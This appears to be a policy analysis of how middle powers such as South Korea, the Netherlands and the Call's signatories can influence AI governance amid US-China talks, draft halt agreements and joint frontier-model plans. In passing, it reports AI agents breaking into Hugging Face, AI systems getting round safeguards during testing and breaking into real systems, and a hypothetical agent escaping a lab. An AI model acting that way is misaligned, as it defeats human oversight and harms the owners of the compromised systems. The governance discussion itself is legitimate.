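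The article defines "Chokepoint World" as fast progress with a large premium. Judging by their names, "Tiered Access" combines slow progress with a large premium, "Transform or Die" fast progress with a small premium, and "Adopt for Advantage" slow progress with a small premium. The table rates each kind of leverage in light of the ASML talks, the AI Act's first months and the lag of open models. These ratings are not Carnegie's.

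| World | Progress | Premium | Chokepoints | Market rules | Option to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Most valuable, and most dangerous to use | Weak | Weak |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Useful until buyers find substitutes | Moderate | Limited to routine uses |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Useful for obtaining chips, less for models | Strong over users, weak over developers | Strong |
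| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Profitable, with little political force | Strong | Strong |

Winter-Levy and his co-authors acknowledge that the two variables are connected. When progress speeds up, the same lag gives the frontier a larger premium. If open models stay six months behind, the largest tasks they can handle are about 71% as large as those frontier models can handle when that size doubles every year, but only about 35% as large when it doubles every four months. On present estimates, progress is fast and the lag on cyber tasks has been shrinking, so the world is somewhere between Chokepoint World and Transform or Die.

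South Korea is a good example to follow because it has some of all four kinds of leverage. It makes advanced memory chips, has a binding AI law and trains its own models. By its science ministry's count, it produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

In **Chokepoint World**, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, and the United States restricts who may use them. Cheap alternatives are too far behind for South Korea to gain leverage by threatening to switch. Korean law can set conditions on models sold in the country, but it cannot make anyone sell them there. South Korea's remaining leverage is its supply of memory chips. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think chokepoints are worth most in the scenarios that endanger middle powers most, which makes sense because a two-month delay sets an American developer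 back further when the frontier is moving quickly. But the superpower's means of retaliation grow too. Seoul would do better to offer a steady supply of memory chips in return for guaranteed access than to threaten an embargo, and to do so before the capability gap becomes large. It might get the models for its government and companies, but it would be unlikely to get a say in how developers test them.

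Slower AI progress would give Washington time to sort foreign customers into tiers of access, and give South Korea time to negotiate its place. Its memory chips and its record as an ally would help. But American buyers would also have more time to develop other suppliers, so the advantage from memory chips would shrink each year. The history of the chip-plant exemptions suggests that Seoul should ask for access that Washington cannot withdraw at will. Korean regulators would also have time to learn how the models work and to write more precise duties for developers.

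**Transform or Die.** In this scenario, open models catch up with frontier models within months, so losing access to frontier models does little harm. South Korea could adapt open models, or its own, to its shipyards, car plants and electronics factories, which hold production data that foreign developers lack. Every other country could also switch to open models, so this option would protect South Korea without giving it special influence. Dangerous capabilities would also spread quickly, so rules for a few frontier developers would address less of the risk, and supervision of banks, hospitals and other users would matter more. South Korea has started with voluntary guidance that asks financial companies to report AI incidents immediately.

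**Adopt for Advantage.** This world is the closest to an ordinary market. Several suppliers offer similar models, so a developer that refuses Korean terms loses sales to one that accepts them. Memory remains a good business, but Washington has less to fear from losing it and less reason to make concessions on AI rules. The Korean threshold would be the weak point, because if developers learn to match the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, its duties will miss models as capable as the ones they cover. The threshold is set in a decree, which a government can usually change more easily than the law itself.

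## What can other countries influence when the United States and China talk alone?

A threat or an offer from the Netherlands or South Korea works only if somebody has to respond to it. No third government took part when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. The two leaders have agreed on very little so far, and their governments give different accounts of what was agreed.

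### The dialogue and the incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for about eight hours a few days before Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. They discussed how their governments might notify each other of AI incidents, according to an Indian opinion piece, The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

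After the visit, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both this statement and the one from China's State Council, which used almost the same sentences but wrote "AI". The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the American term. The Chinese foreign ministry answered only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Since the two sides' accounts differ even on what to call the technology, other governments should be careful about relying on one side's account of anything else.

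Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The Tribune compares the channel with the Cold War hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The public record doesn't show whether Washington would have had to call Beijing in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

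Bessent has suggested topics for the dialogue including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

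Those are two different rules. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles on its own would break the first but might comply with the second, if shooting down a missile is not a "major" action. Bessent used the second, narrower rule again later in the interview and did not define "major".

The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This fits Bessent's description, but the quoted words do not mention the military. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.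 An ally such as Japan can repeat Bessent's words to American commanders, but it has no written text it can use to hold either military to the understanding.

Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on "reasonable regulations", without giving details, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI"; China respects the American wording |
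| Dialogue | Next exchange by November 2026 | Next exchange in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed; "incident" undefined | Agreed; "incident" undefined |
| Military decisions | Human involvement; no autonomy for major actions | AI should remain under human control |

It is unclear whether the dialogue met its November deadline. It did if the "next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted it. But neither AsiaOne nor Frudd mentions a separate session of officials or a working incident channel, so there is little reason to think other governments could have relied on either in mid-November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

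### The meeting with Russia

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi later on 19 November. The three issued a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Its other subjects were reform of the UN, the supply of refined petroleum and the immunity of state officials from international courts, according to both *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) and City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

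Neither summary mentions AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but it quotes no such pledge and may be describing their conversation. There is no sign that Russia accepted the understanding on military decisions.

According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. If they set one up and later used it for AI, Russia would receive warnings that Germany and Japan would not. Russia has no leading frontier developer, so it would be included because of its nuclear weapons.

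The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that the meeting alarmed smaller countries, which feared that the three leaders would make decisions about Ukraine without Kyiv or Europe. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, questioned the EU's absence, according to the Argentine site Impacto Castex's *Xi, Trump y Putin celebraron una cumbre sobre desarme nuclear*. He also thought that the leaders disagreed about practically everything and so could not agree on anything, and if he is right, the EU missed little by not being there.

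### How a deal between two countries affects the rest

A two-party agreement does not legally bind other countries, but it can still change what they are able to do. At the September summit, for example, Trump and Xi agreed that no country may charge tolls on international waterways. Iran was asserting control over the Strait of Hormuz at the time, and it now faces opposition from both countries.

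In AI, the Tribune warns that the two governments may decide between themselves what "incident" and "capability threshold" mean, then present the definitions to the world as fact. Developers would build their reporting systems around those definitions, and a Brazilian regulator who wanted different information would have to ask for a second system. The American proposal in New York covered threats to national security. Under a definition like that, a failure that shut down hospitals in Kenya might not count as an incident.

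If an agent escaped from an American laboratory, Washington might tell Beijing, but it has not promised to tell other countries through the channel. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, argues that India should seek a place in any incident-reporting system because harms that begin elsewhere will reach Indian markets. The EU can demand reports from developers under its own law, but the Commission has still learned of some incidents from the press.

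The two leaders could also trade away other countries' interests, because they discuss AI at the same meetings as tariffs and chips. After Shenzhen, Bessent mentioned that Washington had curtailed China's remote access to advanced chips, many of which are in data centres in South-East Asia. Malaysia would have no part in a decision to change that rule, but its data centres would regain customers if Washington relaxed it in return for Chinese tariff cuts, and lose more if Washington tightened it after a quarrel.

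There is no public evidence of such a trade so far. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs in September, and Bessent gave no specifics about the trade talks in Shenzhen. Taiwan, with its chip factories, probably has the most to fear from such a trade, and Kang reports that Trump and Xi discussed Taiwan when they met alone.

### A draft agreement with two founding members

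Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted a much more ambitious two-party deal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, published in November 2025. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, until it can be made safe. They define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", which is not what the US government means by "super intelligence".

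The United States and China would lead a coalition of states with these rules:

- The coalition prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations.
- It has to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Members also restrict research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

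The ban would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model and a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would rule out new models on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A Chilean university with that many chips could not realistically train a prohibited model, but it would have to accept inspectors if it bought a seventeenth.

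An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues expect the council may later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". They want to keep it small because each additional party whose consent is needed makes the agreement harder to change.

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could claim leverage through their chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Taiwan's technical claim is at least as strong, but China would almost certainly oppose it. The council would expand "as appropriate and necessary", so a country with leverage could argue for a seat but would have no right to one. Chile would have to follow rules it could not help amend.

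### Are two countries enough?

The argument for leaving other countries out has three premises: the United States and China hold nearly all frontier capability, only a very small group can act fast enough, and the rest will follow. Scher and colleagues use a version of each.

The United States and China have an estimated 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, which supports the premise about capability, and Trump has suggested that nobody else is close. But the two countries don't control every step of chipmaking or every building where chips run. The draft relies on records from supply-chain companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to track new chips. It also relies partly on member states' police to find existing ones.

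American export law can force some of this cooperation, but the investigations of Megaspeed suggest that the United States has not always kept track of the chips. Foreign inspectors also need the Malaysian government's permission to enter a data centre there. The United States and China may therefore be able to stop most frontier training on their own, but they would need other governments' help to check that all of it has stopped.

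Speed is a better argument for small groups than for talks between only two countries. The Indian Express concludes that consensus among many states is too slow for AI, citing a UN group of experts on cyber security that first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. But nuclear talks can stall even with very few parties. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, and China has resisted joining such talks for years.

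A quick deal can also depend on partners that act slowly. The Dutch, for example, took almost two years to match American controls on chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-China halt without global enforcement would last only "a couple of years" before the next developer caught up, so a similar delay could use up most of the halt.

They expect the two powers' influence to bring in nearly all other states, with rewards including security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions for those that refuse. Singapore's and Malaysia's cooperative response to the November chip rule gives this some support. A deal would also weaken other countries' bargaining position, because they could no longer threaten to turn to one superpower when the other made demands. The Tribune also links rivalry between the two powers to other countries' leverage, and hopes that competition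 for markets will limit collusion and strengthen the position of countries such as India.

Open-weight models limit what the United States and China could enforce on their own. Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the Indian Express. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new models, but it could not take back the ones that people have downloaded. Adapting such a model also takes far less computing power than training it from scratch. Enforcement would depend on regulators and police in dozens of other countries, who might not put much effort into rules their countries had not written.

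Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", and they want as many members as possible. In their view, two countries can lead and make the decisions while everyone complies. This is more plausible than two countries managing a halt alone, but it gives the others a reason to demand something in return.

The number of countries needed therefore depends on the agreement. The United States and China can warn each other about an accident, or limit their own developers' next training runs, without anyone's help. They would need other countries' help to inspect chips in Malaysia or control models in Brazil. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft currently has no political backing.

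### What Washington and Beijing reject

The US government opposes any central international authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected centralised control at the UN Security Council in September. After the summit with Xi, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

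China officially holds that the UN should have the central role in AI rule-making. It also objects to closed, exclusive groupings, as it did when the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. No other country takes part in China's own dialogue with the United States, but foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called that dialogue an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all".

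Other countries can use both positions. China presents the dialogue as benefiting everyone, so they can ask it to report to the UN on the talks. They would probably do better to ask Washington for something modest, such as a promise to forward warnings to any country at risk. Kratsios would find this harder to dismiss because it would not require a global institution.

### How outsiders can reach the talks

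An ally of one side can ask for a briefing before and after each meeting. The White House promised at the time of the Évian summit to keep in touch with its allies, but none is publicly known to have been briefed on the AI talks with China. Such briefings are usually confidential, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that none took place. A briefed ally could raise its concerns early, but it would know only what American officials chose to share.

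Other countries have a clearer record as hosts, though not on AI. Trump and Xi met in 2025 at Gimhae Air Base in South Korea, and Mint mentions earlier US-China talks in Kuala Lumpur. But no third country hosted their three summits of 2026, which took place in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, or Bessent's meeting with He Lifeng in New York. A host can speak to both delegations and sometimes influence the timing, but it has no right to join the talks. Britain will have such a chance when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

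A third country could also supply verification. Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest, because it has tested both American and Chinese models. But Beijing has no obvious reason to treat its results as neutral, because the institute has done some of this testing with its American counterpart and China does not belong to the international network of testing institutes. The superintelligence draft also gives special weight to verification by the United States and China themselves. Smaller countries could contribute more by hosting monitored data centres, where the draft would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

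The best-documented method is to press the two governments before they meet. Days before the September summit, leaders of 20 countries and the EU issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, asking governments to report serious incidents to one another. The United States and China then agreed on a channel for incidents, but only between themselves. The American proposal for an alert system came from the talks in New York, so the Call may have had no effect on it.

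Britain is trying the same approach with its AI Security Institute's proposed standards, which are meant to be ready for the G20 in Miami. The United States, as host, does not want the G20 to govern AI. Other countries may find it easier to influence the definition of an incident, because neither superpower has published one. A government that brought both capitals a short, workable definition before December would at least be asking them to fill a gap in their own agreement.

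## What can middle powers gain by acting together?

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known argument for joint action in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He urged middle powers to work together so that stronger states could not coerce them. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, paraphrases his warning that countries without a place at the table will be on the menu.

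The argument for acting together starts from dependence on superpowers, which can threaten to withhold essential supplies even from friends. ECFR gives the example of Britain, whose "special relationship" with the United States began to erode when Washington used its technological lead to demand concessions on trade and regulation. A group of buyers has more to offer or refuse than a single buyer. In AI, such a group could demand rules together, or pool its money to build a frontier model and depend less on Washington and Beijing.

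Five months after the speech, a policy adviser at a meeting in the British High Commission in Ottawa complained that the speech had led to little meaningful follow-up. The adviser added that if Carney called for a pause in AI development now, "nothing would happen", which was a reason to build a coalition first. The meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. That same week, Carney reportedly agreed at Évian that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

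### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland organised the largest joint demand so far. By mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in touch with colleagues abroad after an Anthropic researcher warned publicly about the pace of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he told the news agency NTB the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call at the UN's headquarters in New York on 21 September, five days after the interview appeared.

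The official text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently got round safeguards during testing and broken into real computer systems, and it makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
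2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

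The first request is addressed to companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory. Few governments have passed one. The EU and South Korea have, but South Korea did not sign the Call. The signatories outside the EU could have promised to pass such laws, a stronger commitment than asking OpenAI to test its models.

The third request is the most ambitious and the most cautiously worded. It asks governments only to "explore" an institution and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that the Call is not binding and does not create a UN agency or a global testing regime. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre was bolder, comparing the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation.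 An agency of that kind would need access to frontier laboratories, most of which are in the United States and China, and neither country signed.

The first 22 leaders to sign represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined overnight, or the count may include Finland twice.

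France was not on the Call's official list of 21 September, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that week that France had not signed. Other leaders could still endorse the Call, so that list may not be final. Macron pressed for stronger controls on AI at the UN the same week, and in November he produced his own text.

### Who signed the Call, and who signed with Washington

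Eight weeks after the Call, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Only three of the nine had been among the first to sign the Call.

| Participants | First signatory of the Call, 21 September | Signed the San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea | No | Yes |
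| Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the European Commission | Yes | No |
| United States | No | Yes |
| China | No | No |

In a Facebook post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained why Singapore joined the Call. He wrote that Singapore wants to use AI to benefit its people but must also guard against the risks, and that safeguards need international cooperation because these risks cross borders. He also wanted to involve more countries. This reasoning is consistent with signing both texts, because a government can want to protect AI technology from theft and also want developers to test it.

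British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in the week of the Call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, Stanciuc reports. Britain is not known to have given this plan as its reason for staying out of the Call.

The division is less sharp than the two lists make it look. Eight of the Call's 20 countries belong to the US-led Pax Silica, as does the EU. Norway is one of the eight. Its ambassador in Washington, Anniken Huitfeldt, signed on 6 May 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Norway's prime minister launched the Call less than five months later.

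An ambassador signed the Pax Silica declaration for Germany and a director-general signed it for the EU, but Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call themselves. This suggests that the two leaders wanted the public to associate them with controlling AI. Their signatures are weaker evidence of what they would give up to control it, because the Call places very few demands on the signatories themselves.

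### What followed in New York and Paris

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it launched and urged member states to explore the proposed institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The same day, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the risk of losing control of AI, warning that current safeguards were "unravelling".

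The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A day after that, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). So the heads of two American developers were closer to the Call's first two requests than their own government was.

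Guterres gave his farewell address that week, so the Call's supporters will have to persuade his successor. They will also need a place to negotiate, most obviously the May 2027 session of the UN's Global Dialogue. But neither of the countries leading it, South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, was among the Call's first signatories.

The more concrete follow-up took place outside the UN. On 9 November, Macron held video talks with about 50 participants that produced the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as a "common responsibility". The leaders of Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, Britain, Bahrain and Sierra Leone took part, along with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. No official represented the EU, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

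Six of the nine governments whose leaders took part signed the text: France, plus Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which had all signed the September Call too. They agreed to work towards a framework for assessing and managing AI risks, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and improve early warning of incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also favoured more exchanges on risk assessment, but said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

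Companies signed the Paris Call, unlike the September Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised mechanisms for shutting models down. Developers also promised to disclose known risks. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already recommended common testing standards to the Security Council, so the Call may have required little that those two companies did not want. The French group CeSIA says that the Call lacks enforcement power, and Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French announcement.

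### Would national law be quicker?

Some campaigners think governments are using international appeals to avoid work they could do at home. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues that politicians have lost control of companies and mistake this for losing control of a technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, and companies could carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU to enforce its existing AI law and the United States to apply its laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions for those responsible, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

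Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a US-based group that campaigns on AI risks, wants new laws too. He proposes that every country license AI companies before they develop and release a system, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He would also halt work on AI that improves itself.

Both are right that a government does not need the UN's permission to pass or enforce a law. But their proposals run into the problem that Carney described. If Latvia alone excluded OpenAI, Latvian companies would lose a useful product and OpenAI would lose very little revenue. If all 20 countries that signed the Call excluded it, OpenAI would find the loss hard to ignore. A useful next step would therefore be for the signatories to pass the same testing requirement in each parliament. That would take longer than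 signing a statement, but it wouldn't require American or Chinese consent.

### Three plans for building a frontier model together

Even if middle powers make common demands, the models remain under American and Chinese control. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", build competitive models themselves. Twenty-nine researchers and policy specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the paper, which the Oxford Martin School published in November 2025.

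They see two dangers for countries without a frontier model. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI risks data theft, unfavourable terms and loss of access. If it avoids foreign AI to stay independent, it may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. A joint model is meant to let members avoid both dangers.

A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, makes the same case in more practical detail and refers readers to a longer memo, apparently the blueprint. The post does not represent the OECD's position. ECFR wants the EU to start a "club" that would begin with joint research and shared computers.

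| | Abecassis and colleagues | OECD.AI post | ECFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mid-sized economies with AI talent and resources | Countries outside the United States and China | The EU and countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea |
| Money | Probably far more investment than now planned, to keep up with the frontier | Members share the cost of training; each pays for its own use | The EU's €20 billion for computing sites, plus partners' contributions |
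| Compute | Coordinated use of existing and planned machines | German and French supercomputers and five large EU sites | EU sites open to partners that open their own in return |
| Governance | A partnership, with CERN and Airbus as precedents | A few core facilities, shared licences and quick decisions | Development first, common rules possibly later |
| Route to the frontier | Shared early training, then selected research bets; a focus on reliability | More efficient designs; a focus on reliability | New approaches, such as AI for robots, followed by larger scale |

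Middle powers could save money by training an AI model together. Training is expensive but happens once, however many people use the model, while the cost of running it grows with use. Canada and Finland, for example, could share the cost of training and then run the model separately for their own hospitals and ministries.

The blueprint's evidence on talent is less convincing than it first appears. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people born in France or India who now work for American companies. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" such people with an inspiring project, though these researchers would have to leave employers with far more chips.

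ECFR puts development before governance because it believes most middle powers are not interested in common rules, citing India's light-touch approach and Japan's innovation-focused law. The September Call shows that more governments were interested than this suggests, but only two of the six countries that ECFR names as partners, Australia and Canada, were among the first to sign it. Five of the six, all but Canada, signed the San Francisco Declaration, so these likely members of the club have made promises to Washington about AI supply chains before making any to one another.

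### What €20 billion can buy

Europe's existing plans would be enough to train a model above California's threshold for a frontier model. Reaching that threshold takes about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which is already running, has 24,000 processors and would need around 121 days if each works about as fast as an H100. The EU also plans five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. At the same speed per chip, one of them would need about 29 days.

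However, the largest training runs are well above that threshold and keep growing. American technology companies announced more than $300 billion of AI investment in 2025, and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion, according to the OECD.AI post. For 2026, Tom's Hardware reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion, 77% more than the year before. The EU's €20 billion for gigafactories is about 3% of that 2026 total, and the EU will spend it over several years.

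The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because the four companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud customers. The cost of training one model may be a better yardstick. The leading models of 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and according to the OECD.AI post, that will rise to several billion within a few years. A group of rich countries could afford that, but it would then have to pay for the next model and for the failed experiments in between.

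Proponents reply that members need not match American spending. The OECD.AI post cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to leading models at lower cost through better design. Yet DeepSeek publishes its models, so a project that only reached DeepSeek's level would give its members something they can already download. The benefit would be control over their own next version, since DeepSeek might not publish its next one, and countries would have to decide whether that assurance is worth billions of dollars.

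Abecassis and colleagues propose a better strategy: competing on reliability. Banks and hospitals need AI they can trust and control, and many hesitate to use models that make unpredictable mistakes. A consortium with strong data protection and stable courts might serve them well even without the most capable model. It would gain revenue and some independence, but it would have less influence over frontier risks because others would still control the most dangerous models.

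### What governments have paid for so far

Governments have so far paid mostly for computers, which many kinds of research can use. The closest they have come to a joint frontier project is the European Frontier AI Initiative. France and Germany announced it in November 2025, with the backing of 30 leading AI researchers, to attract public and private money. The European Commission is also involved. CFG, a European think tank, expected it to start in the first quarter of 2026 as the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative. These announcements and forecasts do not show how much money the project has received.

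Canada and Norway have made a smaller agreement, which does not oblige either country to spend anything. In a March 2026 joint statement published by the Norwegian government (2026), their ministers "committed to explore collaboration" in several "potential areas", including access to compute and frontier models designed for safety from the start. Norway's digital minister, Karianne Tung, said that Norway wanted "robust options" in AI and language models tailored to its needs, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026).

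Governments often do not want to send sensitive data abroad, so France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are studying federated learning. Each country trains the model on its own machines and shares what the model has learned, while the data stays at home. This works well for medical records, but it is harder to use for a frontier model because the chips training it have to exchange results constantly, and long distances slow them down.

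### The case for putting national interests first

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers cannot have much influence on how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that safety advocates harm their own cause by claiming otherwise. He criticizes common political demands more than joint model-building.

He says the EU's AI Act is unpopular and has faced repeated delays, and he expects that a developer that finds a rule too burdensome will get the US administration to intervene. He thinks most people who make important decisions about AI have not heard of an earlier appeal at the UN for "red lines", or agreed limits on AI. In his view, the UN has no real power over a subject if a major power objects, and no US government will let other countries dictate its AI policy.

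He also doesn't expect this to improve. European privacy law spread abroad partly because mid-level officials built it up before most politicians were paying attention. By the time opposition grew, companies had already adapted. AI now has presidents' attention, so the US government notices foreign rules early and can threaten to retaliate.

A paper by the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI proposes that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht gives the organisations credit for being honest about what real pressure would take. But he considers the plan politically impossible, because the countries would have no way to back out and any of them could profit by deserting the others.

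He also thinks the attempt does damage, because American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import, and governments elsewhere stop listening to advocates who ask them to use scarce leverage on a global cause. He would have advocates help middle powers prepare for the effects of AI. Criminals may use AI against rich countries whose governments are slow to build defences. If AI moves income from workers to American companies, the United States can tax those companies and redistribute the money, but a middle power can do little.

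Events since the summer support much of Leicht's argument. Trump rejected international governance within a day of the Call, and the EU had not announced a fine under the AI Act by early December. But public attention has also had effects that the argument does not account for. It led 22 leaders to sign the Call at short notice and gave American companies a reason to join the Paris Call. An advocate at the Ottawa meeting reported, after a trip to California, that some employees of frontier developers want middle powers to "step up to the plate". This account is second-hand and anonymous, but it suggests that some people inside the companies support outside pressure.

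The trade-off that worries Leicht is also greater for advocates than for governments. A small organisation has to choose between lobbying for a treaty and helping a ministry defend its hospitals, whereas Finland can do both. Signing the Call used up almost none of the signatories' leverage, because they threatened nobody.

Leicht criticises advocates who oppose joint European models because they fear adding another competitor to the AI race. He considers cost the sound objection. He concedes that middle powers might influence AI development again if they first became strong by pursuing their own interests. This is close to the view of Abecassis and colleagues, who expect a successful partnership to give its members more influence in global governance.

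### Are these countries already too dependent?

The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts the middle-power project in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). He argues that smaller nations are "already dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make their problems worse. He was writing after Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, a summit he called "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling".

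A joint AI model illustrates the difficulty. The gigafactories need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so the United States could use its export controls to slow the project when it most needed hardware. The members would also keep using American models while they built their own, and many rely on American troops.

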